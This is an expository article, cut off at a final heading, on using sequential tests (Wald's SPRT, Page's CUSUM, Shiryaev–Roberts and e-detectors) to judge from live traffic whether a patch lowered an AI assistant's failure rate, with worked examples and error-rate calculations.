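# Sequential tests for confirming that a patch lowered an AI model's failure rate

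## What would it take to show that a patch lowered a failure rate?

A sequential test is a statistical procedure that examines data as they arrive and stops when the evidence crosses a threshold. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one for industrial quality control during the Second World War, and E. S. Page published a version for continuous monitoring in 1954. Operators of AI systems can now use these tests to judge from live requests whether a patch has made a failure rarer. A patch here is any change to a running system meant to reduce a failure, such as retraining the model, rewriting its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), adding a filter, fixing code or rolling back to an earlier version.

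Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of requests, for example by citing a nonexistent document, and its developers ship a patch meant to halve that rate to 0.5%. Over the next week, the operator checks 100 requests and finds no failures. At the old rate, the operator would expect one failure on average but would still see none 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), so this result is only weak evidence that the patch worked.

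### Requests as a stream of failures and successes

In the simplest model, each request either fails or succeeds, and we ignore everything else about it. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a request produces the defined failure. The baseline rate, p0, is the failure rate before the patch, which is 1% for this assistant. The target rate, p1, is the lower rate that the operator wants the test to detect, here 0.5%. At first, we also assume that outcomes are independent, so one failure does not make another more likely.

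A test signals that the failure rate has dropped when it crosses its threshold. If the rate has not dropped, this is a false signal. If the rate has dropped but the test ends without a signal, this is a missed improvement. When a test has no fixed end, a weaker test has a longer delay, which is the number of requests between the patch and the signal. A higher threshold makes false signals rarer but also lengthens the delay.

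Statisticians call a false signal a Type I error and a missed improvement a Type II error. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest change that a test should have a good chance of finding. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015), a paper on online experiments, describes how hard it is to choose this effect before any data exist. An experiment will take too long if the chosen effect is too small, and will probably miss a real improvement if it is too large. The target rate is hard to choose for the same reason. A test tuned to 0.5% may well miss a patch that lowered the rate to 0.8%.

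### Four meanings of "the fix worked"

People who report that a fix worked may mean that the failure rate is lower than before. A fall from 1% to 0.9% would make that claim true, but showing it requires reliable estimates of both the old and new rates.

They may mean instead that the rate is below some tolerable level. That claim needs no baseline. An assistant that has always failed on 0.5% of requests meets a limit of 1% without having improved, and a patch can halve the failure rate but still leave it too high for an operator who can tolerate only 0.2%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) draws this distinction for safety benchmarks and calls the comparison the harder task. A test that passes a system only if it has no failures on 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing one that fails 1% of the time, whereas reliably detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%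 takes thousands of prompts for each version.

A stronger claim is that the failure is gone, meaning that p is now zero. No finite run of successes can establish this, because a small enough failure rate could produce the same run. Engineers therefore often try to reproduce the original failure and check that the patch prevents it. Even this is difficult with agents, which are language models that act through software tools. *Chronicle* (2026) reports that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces the chain of model calls and tool calls that went wrong. A rerun may therefore succeed because it followed a different chain, even if the patch had no effect.

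*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records the tools' responses and injects the identical fault into each rerun. On the weakest agent tested, a rule to retry raised success after timeouts from as little as 30% of cases to 100%. When a tool returned stale data, success stayed at about 30% to 40%, whatever the mitigation. These reruns are good evidence of how a patch handles a known fault, but they don't estimate how often that fault, or an unknown related one, occurs in live traffic.

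Showing that a patch lowered the failure rate also requires showing that the patch caused the drop. Easier requests or a different mix of users could lower the rate in the same week, and a test on the stream of outcomes would detect that drop just as readily. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes randomised trials as the standard way to infer the effects of product changes. For a patch, that means keeping a randomly chosen share of traffic on the unpatched version over the same period, as a concurrent control.

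### Why zero failures is weak evidence

A clean record can still put a ceiling on the failure rate. If the rate is p and outcomes are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Look for the largest p at which such a run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This approximate upper 95% bound on the failure rate after n requests with no failures is called the rule of three. The 95% means that, whatever the true rate, a bound computed this way falls below it in at most 5% of samples.

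In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the records were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

The rule gives these bounds for the assistant. The last two columns show how often a run that long would occur if the patch had no effect and if it exactly met its target.

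| Requests without a failure | Upper 95% bound | Chance of such a run at 1% | Chance of such a run at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | under 1 in a trillion | about 3 in 10 million |

The week without failures gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, three times the baseline. The patch could even have raised the rate, since an assistant that fails on 2% of requests would still have a 13% chance of a week without failures.

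After 300 requests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate only just reaches the baseline. If the patch lowers the rate to 0.5%, as its developers hoped, the model will still fail at least once in 300 requests 78% of the time, and a single failure raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. A test that requires 300 clean requests will therefore usually miss a patch that worked.

3,000 trials without a failure would be strong evidence of a drop, much stronger than the target requires, because an assistant with a 0.5% failure rate would average 15 failures over that many trials. The true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, which would mean 1,000 failures a month on a service with a million monthly requests.

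The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object more broadly in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a cautious upper bound can backfire when used in a later decision. They argue that analysts should state what they already know and work from there. Here, the operator knows that the assistant used to fail on 1% of requests. The operator can therefore ask how much better the target rate explains the clean run than this baseline rate does, which is more useful than asking how high the rate could be.

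A run of 100 clean requests, meaning requests without a failure, is 1.65 times as likely if the patch lowered the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% as it is if the rate stayed at 1%. An operator who initially thought the two equally likely would then put the probability of the drop at 62%. Kaur calculates that it takes 138 clean requests to double the odds of the drop and 458 to multiply them by ten.

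These figures assume that the requests are independent and that someone would have noticed a failure. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) shows how much the first assumption can matter. An agent never broke a certain rule in 456 runs, which puts the bound at 0.66% if every run counts separately. But the runs covered only 114 tasks, and the bound rises to 2.6% if the tasks are the independent units. On the second assumption, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads "no events" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked.

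### Fixed samples and early looks

Since a good patch usually leaves some failures behind, the operator needs a method that counts them. The textbook method is a fixed-sample test, in which the operator decides in advance how many requests to examine from before the patch and how many from after, collects them all, and compares the two failure rates once. If the rate after the patch is lower by more than chance would plausibly produce, the operator concludes that the failure rate fell.

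The number of requests needed depends on the error rates the operator will accept. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur calculates about 3,679 for each version, which gives a 5% chance of a false signal if nothing changed and an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The operator would expect about 37 failures before the patch and 18 after it, so the conclusion would rest on a difference of about 19 failures among more than 7,000 requests. At 100 checked requests a week, the batch for the patched version would take almost 37 weeks.

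Perini and colleagues report that experimenters frequently watch their results and stop early, although doing so breaks the guarantee on false signals. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, explains the problem with a test examined after 200 observations and again after 500. If there is no real difference, but the first look is favourable and the second is not, an experimenter who stops at the first favourable look reports a success, while one who waits for the end reports no effect. If only the second look is favourable, both report a success. Stopping at the first favourable look can therefore only add false signals.

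Checking the data more often without adjusting the test raises the chance of a false signal. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recall McPherson's figure for clinical trials, where ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false-signal rate to nearly 20%. Miller gets 26.1% from checking after every one of 150 observations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes a simulated survey in which respondents chose at random, so there was no effect to find. A conventional 5% test, repeated after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, falsely detected an effect in about 35% of 1,000 simulations.

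Johari and colleagues note that if the test is repeated as data accumulate, with no limit on the number of observations, the false positive rate goes to 100%. The random difference between two identical versions shrinks with more data, but so does the difference required for significance, and eventually the random difference exceeds it.

None of these calculations used rare failures, and Miller's test counted differences in either direction, so the percentages do not carry over exactly to the assistant. The same mechanism still applies, and the rule of three does not prevent it. An operator might declare success at the first run of 300 clean requests, restarting the count after each failure. At the old failure rate, each attempt has a 4.9% chance of succeeding, but the operator can make many attempts, so an assistant that the patch did not improve will produce the required run after about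 1,900 requests on average.

A sequential test accounts in advance for repeated looks at the data. Gluud and Thorlund describe McPherson's remedy for ten planned looks, which keeps the overall false-signal rate at 5% by requiring significance at the 1.07% level each time. Wald's and Page's tests update the evidence after every observation, and some later methods stay valid under any schedule of checks.

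Most of these methods were developed for production lines, where a signal usually means trouble. Monitoring of language models also uses signals as warnings. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes alarms on deployed models that would lead to recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes an existing tool, agentrial, that applies Page's method to detect when agents drift from their earlier performance.

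After a patch, the signal is the result everyone hopes for, so a false one has different consequences than it would on a factory chart. When a factory chart raises a false alarm, someone inspects a healthy machine, finds nothing wrong and restarts the line. But if a test wrongly confirms a patch, the operator declares the assistant repaired, closes the incident and withdraws the extra checking. One request in a hundred still fails, and these failures are now less likely to be noticed.

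## How do Wald's sequential test and Page's CUSUM work?

Both tests keep a running total of evidence. They score each request the same way and differ in what they do when the total falls.

### The score for one request

A success has probability 0.99 at the baseline rate of 1% and 0.995 at the target rate of 0.5%, so it is about 1.005 times as likely at the target rate. A failure has probability 0.01 at the baseline and 0.005 at the target, so it is half as likely. These quotients are likelihood ratios. When requests are independent, we multiply their ratios to get the ratio for the whole stream. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is easier to track:

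- success: ln(0.995 / 0.99) ≈ +0.00504
- failure: ln(0.005 / 0.01) ≈ −0.693

Each number is the log-likelihood ratio for one request. Dividing 0.693 by 0.00504 gives about 138, so one failure cancels about 138 clean requests. This matches Kaur's figure of 138, because that many clean requests double the odds and a single failure halves them.

The same two formulas work for any outcome with two values. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, applies them to bad surgical outcomes instead of failed requests, with one total for deterioration and another for improvement.

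The total is useful because the direction it drifts depends on the failure rate. At the old failure rate, the average score per request is 0.99 × 0.00504 − 0.01 × 0.693 ≈ −0.0019, so the total falls by about 1.9 per thousand requests. At the target rate, the average is about +0.0015, so the total rises by about 1.5 per thousand. Michèle Basseville and Igor Nikiforov build their textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* on the property that a change in the underlying rate flips the sign of the average score.

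The total drifts upward on average if the failure rate is below about 0.72%, or one failure in every 139 requests, and downward if the rate is higher. A test tuned to 0.5% may therefore miss a patch that lowered the rate to 0.8%, because the total would still drift downward.

### Wald's two thresholds

Wald (1945) set out the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The total starts at zero, and the operator keeps watching until it reaches an upper or a lower threshold. The operator concludes that the failure rate has dropped to the target if the total reaches the upper threshold, and that it hasn't if the total reaches the lower one.

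The thresholds follow from the error rates the operator will accept. Suppose the test signals once the stream so far is at least 18 times as likely at the target rate as at the baseline rate. Every stream that produces a signal is at least 18 times less likely at the baseline, so the total probability of a signal is also at least 18 times smaller there. If the test catches 90% of real drops to the target, it gives a false signal at most 90% / 18 = 5% of the time.

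Running the argument backwards gives Wald's formulas. Write α for the probability of a false signal and β for the probability of a missed improvement. For α = 5% and β = 10%:

- upper threshold: ln((1 − β) / α) = ln(0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 2.89
- lower threshold: ln(β / (1 − α)) = ln(0.10 / 0.95) ≈ −2.25

If the assistant never fails, the test signals after 574 requests, and each failure adds about 138 to the number of clean requests needed. Four failures in a row at the start would end the test at the lower threshold.

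The formulas would be exact if the total always landed on a threshold. For this assistant, the total lands very close to the upper threshold when it crosses it, because each success raises it by only 0.005. A single failure, however, can take it as much as 0.69 past the lower threshold. The evidence against a drop is then stronger than the operator required, so the test misses fewer than 10% of real improvements. In exchange, the false-signal rate can rise slightly above 5%, though never above 1 in 18, or 5.6%.

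The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives the usual approximation for the test's average length, which is the average final total divided by the average score per request. At the target rate, the test ends near 2.89 in 90% of cases and near −2.25 in the other 10%, so the average final total is about 2.38. With an average score of 0.00155 per request, the test takes about 1,540 requests on average. At the old rate, the same calculation gives about 1,030. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates and known baseline would need roughly 2,600 requests at either rate.

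Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that this saving is the largest possible. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) states that no test with equal or lower error rates has a smaller average length at either of the two failure rates, provided that the observations are independent and follow the same distribution throughout. The theorem does not cover failure rates in between. At 0.72%, where the total has no drift, the assistant's test would take close to 2,000 requests on average and could end with either conclusion. The Kiefer–Weiss problem is to find the test that is quickest at such an intermediate value.

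### Page's restart at zero

Wald's test is designed for a rate that stays fixed from the first observation. Page wanted to monitor a production line that may run well for months and then go wrong at an unknown time. If an inspector kept one Wald total through the good months, it would drift far below zero, and the first weeks of bad output would only bring it back up. Ending the test at the lower threshold wouldn't solve this, because the line still needs watching afterwards.

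Page's solution in 1954 was to stop the total from going negative. For the assistant, where the change of interest is a drop in failures, the rule after each request is:

S = max(0, S + score)

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total, S, that starts at zero. Each success adds 0.00504 to S, and each failure subtracts 0.693. If S would become negative, the test resets it to zero. The test signals when S reaches its threshold.

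Basseville and Nikiforov show that this is equivalent to running a series of Wald tests, each with a lower threshold of zero. If a test ends at the lower threshold, the operator discards it and starts another with the next request. The series stops the first time a test reaches the upper threshold. Page chose zero on intuition, and later work proved it optimal.

Suppose the CUSUM uses the same upper threshold as before, 2.89. A failure within the first 137 requests of a link ends that link, because the CUSUM has not yet risen enough to offset the drop a failure causes. At the old failure rate, a link lasts about 170 requests on average and has a 1.8% chance of ending in a false signal. At the target rate, the chance of ending in a signal rises to 32%.

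This changes what the threshold means. In Wald's test, a threshold of 2.89 corresponds to a false-signal probability of about 5%. A CUSUM never ends in a verdict of "no drop", so it is certain to produce a false signal eventually, even if the assistant's failure rate never changed. The operator can only use the threshold to control how long that takes on average.

An equivalent calculation makes the CUSUM's restart easier to understand. S equals the current value of Wald's total, kept without restarts, minus the lowest value that total has reached so far, including its starting value of zero. The CUSUM therefore measures how far the evidence has risen from its lowest point.

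Reynolds and Stoumbos worked out this chart for individual pass-or-fail outcomes in 1999 and called it the Bernoulli CUSUM, after the name for a sequence of independent yes-or-no trials. They found that it detects a change in the failure rate substantially faster than the traditional chart, which groups items into samples and plots the proportion that failed in each. They also showed that recording only the number of good items between consecutive failures produces the same chart, so the operator of a service that rarely fails can keep a short list of these counts instead of logging every success.

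### One stream through both tests

Suppose that after the patch the assistant fails three times, after successive runs of 80, 150 and 300 requests without a failure, and then handles 420 more without failing. Both tests use the upper threshold of 2.89.

| What happens next | Wald's total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 80 clean requests | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| Failure | −0.290 | 0 (restart) |
| 150 clean requests | 0.466 | 0.756 |
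| Failure | −0.228 | 0.063 |
| 300 clean requests | 1.284 | 1.574 |
| Failure | 0.591 | 0.881 |
| 399 clean requests | 2.601 | 2.891 (signal) |
| 21 more clean requests | 2.706 | already stopped |

The first failure comes after only 80 clean requests, so it resets the CUSUM to zero. The second comes after 150 more, just enough to keep the CUSUM above zero. The third subtracts the same amount, but by then the total is large enough to stay above zero. The CUSUM signals on the 399th clean request of the last run, which is the 932nd request overall.

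Wald's test reaches the end of the stream without a decision. Its total is 2.71, and it would need another 37 clean requests to reach a decision. The gap between the columns stays at 0.290 from the first failure onward, because that is how far Wald's total fell below zero at its lowest point. The CUSUM was reset to zero, while Wald's test needed 58 extra successes to get back there. The choice of test depends partly on whether the operator should disregard early failures that came after a patch with a known date.

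Wald's test is undecided here, even though the assistant failed only 3 times in 953 requests and the old rate predicts 9 or 10 failures. If the operator had planned a single check at exactly 953 requests, 3 failures would have been enough to declare a drop, since an unchanged assistant would fail 3 or fewer times only about 1.4% of the time. Wald's test requires stronger evidence because it checks the data after every request. The observed results are 15 times as likely at the target rate as at the old one, and the test's threshold for declaring a drop is 18 times.

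The operator must also decide what to do after a signal. Lau and Gandy (2012), in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts*, point out that factories reset the chart to zero because someone has just repaired the machine, but a hospital can't be reset in this way. Without a reset, the chart's total can climb so high that it stays above the threshold long after conditions have reversed, so they put a ceiling on the total.

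*Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) gives an example in which the process changes at time 20 and changes back at time 60. With a ceiling, the chart signals from time 33 to 66. Without one, it keeps signalling until time 86. The same delay could occur with a patch that works for a while and then stops. A thousand requests at the target rate add about 1.5 to the total, and removing that takes about 800 requests at the old rate.

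### Computing the average wait for a signal

The standard measure of a CUSUM's performance is the average number of observations to signal (ANOS), which Page called the average run length. The operator wants a long ANOS if the failure rate hasn't changed and a short one if it has dropped.

The next value of S depends only on its current value and the next outcome, which makes S a Markov chain. We can therefore compute its average time to reach the threshold by solving a set of simple equations. D. Brook and D. A. Evans introduced this method for control charts in 1972.

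For example, suppose a prototype fails on two requests out of three, and a patch is meant to bring that down to one in three. A success scores ln((2/3) / (1/3)) = ln 2, and a failure scores −ln 2. In units of ln 2, S goes up by one after a success and down by one after a failure, but never below zero. We set the chart to signal when S reaches 3.

Before the signal, S can only be 0, 1 or 2. Write E0, E1 and E2 for the average number of further requests from each of these values. If the patch did nothing, a success has probability 1/3 and a failure 2/3, so:

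- E0 = 1 + (1/3)E1 + (2/3)E0
- E1 = 1 + (1/3)E2 + (2/3)E0
- E2 = 1 + (2/3)E1

The 1 in each line counts the next request, and the other terms are the average waits from wherever S goes after it. The last line has no term for a success because a success there produces the signal. Solving the equations gives E2 = 21, E1 = 30 and E0 = 33, so an unimproved prototype gives a false signal after 33 requests on average. If we swap the two probabilities to represent a patch that met its target, E0 falls to 6.4.

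| Threshold (units of ln 2) | ANOS if nothing changed | ANOS at the target rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 33 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 78 | 9.2 |

A CUSUM is worth using because each step up more than doubles the wait for a false signal but adds fewer than three requests to the wait for a true one.

The calculation for the assistant is the same but has more equations. If we scale S so that each success adds 1, a failure lowers it by about 138 and the threshold is 574, so S has 574 possible values below the threshold. A computer solves the equations immediately. The ANOS is about 9,600 requests if the failure rate is still 1% and about 1,400 if the patch lowered it to 0.5%.

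The earlier rule of declaring success at the first long clean run would need 455 clean requests in a row to match the CUSUM's 9,600 requests between false signals. It would then take about 1,760 requests on average to confirm the drop. That is 360 more than the CUSUM takes, because the rule discards all the evidence at each failure, while the CUSUM subtracts only the evidence that the failure provides against a drop.

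The average waiting time can mislead because waiting times vary widely, so Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, prefers the median. At Sandia National Laboratories, Crowder designed a Bernoulli CUSUM to detect an increase, rather than a decrease, in the defect rate of an expensive electronic part, which was normally 0.5%. When the rate doubled to 1%, the median wait was 881 parts, but one run in twenty signalled within 172 parts and another one in twenty took more than 3,500.

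The timing of false signals varies just as widely. The assistant's figure of 9,600 requests is a mean, and roughly half of all false signals would come within the first 7,000.

A CUSUM can signal a good or bad stretch that does not last. On past production data, Crowder's chart signalled near part 1,800, where 4 failures had occurred within 61 parts. But the defect rate over the whole record was only 0.2%, well below normal, and Crowder concluded that the problem had not persisted.

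### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

To judge whether any rule is better than Page's, we need a definition of "better" that works when nobody knows when the change will happen. Gary Lorden supplied one in 1971. Among rules whose ANOS is at least a required length, γ, when nothing changes, the best is the one with the shortest average delay in its worst case. A rule's worst case is the combination of change time and earlier observations, out of all those possible, that gives the longest average delay.

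Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that simple rules, including Page's, come close to the best possible as γ grows. We can think of a CUSUM as starting a new one-sided Wald test at every request, with an upper threshold but no lower one, and signaling as soon as any of these tests reaches that threshold. Lorden used this to show that a CUSUM with threshold h has an ANOS of at least e^h when nothing has changed, and that the shortest possible worst-case delay grows like ln γ divided by the average score after the change.

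Neither formula predicts well when failures are rare. With h = 2.89, the first guarantees an ANOS of only 18 requests, but the true figure is about 9,600. The bound is this loose because it treats tests started at different requests almost as if they were separate chances of a false signal, when tests that start one request apart are nearly identical if a success scores only 0.005. The second formula gives a delay of about 5,900 requests for γ = 9,600, but the true delay is about 1,400. It does correctly predict how the delay grows for large γ, where doubling the wait for a false signal adds about 450 requests to the delay.

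Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any required γ, not only a large one. The proof also shows that the worst case is a change that comes when S is at zero, its lowest possible value. We computed the ANOS of 1,400 from a start at zero, so it is also the assistant's worst-case average delay.

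The theorem rests on several assumptions, and a patched AI system can break all of them.

The CUSUM treats both failure rates as known. In practice, the operator estimates the baseline from past failures. If the true baseline was 0.7% and the operator recorded it as 1%, the total would drift slightly upward even if the patch did nothing, and a false signal would arrive after fewer than 3,000 requests on average instead of 9,600. The target rate is also a guess. If the patch lowered the failure rate to something other than 0.5%, the CUSUM would still be usable, but a different tuning would have detected the change faster.

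It also assumes that the requests are independent. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1981 that Wald's test remains close to optimal for many kinds of dependent data when the permitted error rates are very small, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews Lai's work on detecting changes. But these results apply to tests whose scores account for the dependence, so they don't cover an operator who adds up 0.00504 and −0.693 without adjusting for it.

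The change must also be permanent. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that the classical criteria may be the wrong ones for a change that comes and goes, if detecting it after it has ended is of little use. A temporary pause in a model's failures is one such change.

Lau and Gandy's version of the theorem assumes scores that vary smoothly, but our pass-or-fail data produce only two score values. The ANOS can therefore change only in steps, and the operator may be unable to hit the required γ exactly. This makes little practical difference for the assistant, because one step of the threshold changes the ANOS by less than 1%.

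The worst-case criterion is open to dispute because it measures a rule's performance under the most unfavourable history that could precede the change, however unlikely that history is. Pollak proposed a milder criterion in 1985, which favours a different statistic.

### The Shiryaev–Roberts alternative

The main rival to the CUSUM is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed separately in the 1960s. A CUSUM looks for the single starting point that makes the evidence for a change strongest. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence over all possible starting points. It works with likelihood ratios instead of their logarithms, and Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, gives the rule as:

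R = (1 + previous R) × likelihood ratio

R starts at zero. For the assistant, each success multiplies the bracket by about 1.005 and each failure halves it. The 1 in the bracket represents the possibility that the change happened just before the current request.

The threshold is unusually easy to set because R grows by one per request on average if nothing has changed, so the average wait for a false signal is almost equal to the threshold. To match the CUSUM's average wait of 9,600 requests, the operator sets the threshold at 9,600. On the stream from the table, R reaches about 7,500 by the end of the last clean run and doesn't signal. To signal, it would need about 469 clean requests in that run, compared with 399 for the CUSUM.

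A single stream can't show whether CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts is better. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes the theoretical criteria by which each is optimal. The CUSUM is optimal under Lorden's worst-case criterion. Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal when we average the delay over all possible change times. According to Tajer, it is also optimal when the change comes long after monitoring began and the operator has restarted the procedure after many false alarms.

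Pollak's criterion lies between these. It assumes the change comes at the worst moment, but averages over the prior histories in which the test has not already signalled. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* derived an almost optimal rule, Shiryaev–Roberts with a randomly chosen starting value. Its shortfall from the optimum shrinks to zero as γ grows, but the best rule for a given finite γ remained unknown in general for four decades.

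Tajer solved that problem in 2026. The method finds the best achievable delay for any finite γ and constructs rules that come as close to it as desired. These rules have the Shiryaev–Roberts form, except that the 1 in the formula and the threshold can both vary over time. In one model with pass-or-fail outcomes, Tajer proved that the optimum is strictly better than any Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a constant threshold, even one with the best fixed starting value.

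## Which test fits when the date of the patch is known?

Wald's test fits when the date of the patch is known, because the operator already knows when the failure rate should have dropped and only needs to find out whether it did. The CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure are designed to detect a change that could come at any time.

### Starting the test at the patch

If the patch takes full effect at once, every later request is evidence about that effect, so the operator can start Wald's total at zero with the first patched request and never restart it. With the earlier thresholds, the test confirms the improvement after 574 requests in a row without a failure.

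An operator willing to keep waiting can drop the lower threshold. The test then signals when the total reaches ln 20 ≈ 3.00, which means the stream is 20 times as likely at the target rate as at the baseline rate. If the patch did nothing, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that value. If the patch met its target, the test signals after about 1,940 requests on average.

*E-detectors* (2022) defines a sequential test by this lifetime limit on false signals. A CUSUM, which is certain to signal eventually, doesn't meet it.

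### From an average wait to a probability

An operator who uses a CUSUM anyway will want to know how likely a false signal is during the period of interest. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that the wait for a false signal approaches an exponential distribution as the threshold rises. This is the distribution of the wait for an event that is equally likely at every moment. It appears here because the chart keeps falling back to zero, and each return begins a new, almost independent attempt with the same small chance of success. So, approximately:

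probability of a false signal within n requests ≈ 1 − e^(−n / ANOS)

With an ANOS of 10,000, the probability of a false alarm during a trial of 5,000 requests is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. To hold that probability to 5%, the operator needs an ANOS of 5,000 / −ln(0.95), or about 97,500.

Limiting the CUSUM's chance of a false signal to 5% over the first 5,000 requests means raising its threshold from 2.89 to about 5.0, which increases the average wait for a true signal from 1,400 requests to about 2,800. Wald's test without a lower threshold needs an average of 1,940 requests, and its 5% limit covers all future requests. If the patch takes effect on its recorded date, the CUSUM therefore needs over 40% more data and gives a weaker guarantee.

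The exponential formula describes the CUSUM, but a long ANOS alone doesn't prevent false alarms in the first few thousand requests. A rule that tosses a coin at the start, signals at once on heads, and otherwise signals after 20,000 requests also has an ANOS of 10,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) describes such false alarms as front-loaded. They would do particular harm right after a patch, when the operator is hoping to see that the patch worked.

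*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) limits the chance of an early false signal for a large family of rules, those that signal when an e-detector reaches a threshold b. An e-detector is a running statistic whose average when the operator stops, if nothing has changed, is at most the average number of requests observed by then, whatever the stopping rule. The probability of a false signal within n requests is therefore at most n/b. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an e-detector, so a threshold of 100,000 guarantees at most a 5% chance of a false signal within 5,000 requests, without the exponential approximation.

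Hospitals face the same problem when they monitor quality of care. In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) choose the threshold to limit false alarms over a fixed number of patients. A tester can copy their method by simulating many records of a fixed length at the unchanged failure rate, running the CUSUM through each without stopping, and noting the highest value it reaches. For a 5% false-signal probability, the threshold is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. The method controls false alarms but can still miss real changes when data are scarce. In the smallest hospitals, which averaged seven relevant patients a year, most of the simulated charts failed to detect a real deterioration within the year.

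### What the restarts throw away

The CUSUM needs a higher threshold because it can't fall below zero, so it can discard evidence from earlier failures. Suppose the assistant fails 15 times in the first 1,000 requests after the patch and then handles 574 in a row without a failure. The CUSUM signals an improvement by the end of that run, if it hasn't already, because it was at zero or higher when the run began. Yet the assistant has failed on 15 of 1,574 requests since the patch, or 0.95%, and about 16 failures would be expected at the old rate.

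Wald's total was −5.4 after the first 1,000 requests. By then, the version of the test that has a lower threshold had already ended with the conclusion that the rate had not dropped. Without a lower threshold, the total would be −2.5 at the end of the clean run, still far below the level that signals a drop.

Each restart is another opportunity for the test to signal wrongly that an ineffective patch worked. With the threshold of 2.89, about 29 attempts fit into 5,000 requests. Each attempt has a 1.8% chance of a false signal, so the chance of at least one is roughly 40%.

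The CUSUM would give the right result for this stream, however, if the patch reached nobody until request 1,000. The old version would then have produced the 15 failures, so they shouldn't count against the new one.

### When the recorded date is not the real one

Operators often release a patch to a small share of traffic first. Caches can keep serving old answers, and some users update their software late. Someone may also have changed a prompt or a filter without recording it. So the failure rate may drop before the official date or well after it.

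Wald's test works especially poorly during a gradual rollout. If half the traffic has the patch, the overall failure rate is 0.75%, and at that rate the test's total still drifts downward. On average, the evidence counts against the patch until the patch covers about 56% of requests. The best remedy is to log which version answered each request and test only the requests answered by the patched version, which restores a known starting point.

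Without such a log, a patch that takes effect later than recorded can mislead or delay Wald's test. If it takes effect 1,000 requests late, the test with both thresholds has about a 54% chance of having already concluded that the rate did not drop. Without the lower threshold, the test's total will have fallen by about 1.9 on average, and the test will need roughly 3,200 requests from the true start. The CUSUM with an ANOS of 97,500 needs at most 2,800 on average, whenever the change comes. It is faster than Wald's test without the lower threshold if the patch is more than about 500 to 700 requests late.

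*Detecting a downward shift in a proportion using a geometric CUSUM chart* (Bourke, 2019) gives an industrial example of this situation. For three years, 4.5% of a factory's items have been defective. In recent months, the factory has made a change that may lower this rate, but nobody knows how long the change will take to have an effect. Bourke designs a CUSUM chart to detect a fall to 3%, with an average of about 52 defective items between false signals.

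That is one false signal per 1,150 items. Bourke's tables for similar rates imply that a real drop would take about 280 items to detect. By the exponential formula, an unchanged line has a 22% chance of producing a false signal within those 280 items. A signal is therefore a reasonable prompt to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the improvement worked.

An operator who can narrow down the date can use the detector described in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), which starts a test at each possible date, multiplies each test's evidence by a weight, and adds up the results. If the weights sum to no more than one, the total probability of a false signal stays below the chosen level however long the detector runs. With all the weight on the patch date, this is Wald's test without a lower threshold. If a rollout had four stages and any of them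 could have caused the drop, the operator could give each a weight of one quarter. The evidence from the true stage would then have to reach at most 80 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, which adds no more than about 900 requests to the average. This detector is roughly as fast as the stricter CUSUM, and its 5% limit on false signals doesn't expire after 5,000 requests.

### Estimating when the rate dropped

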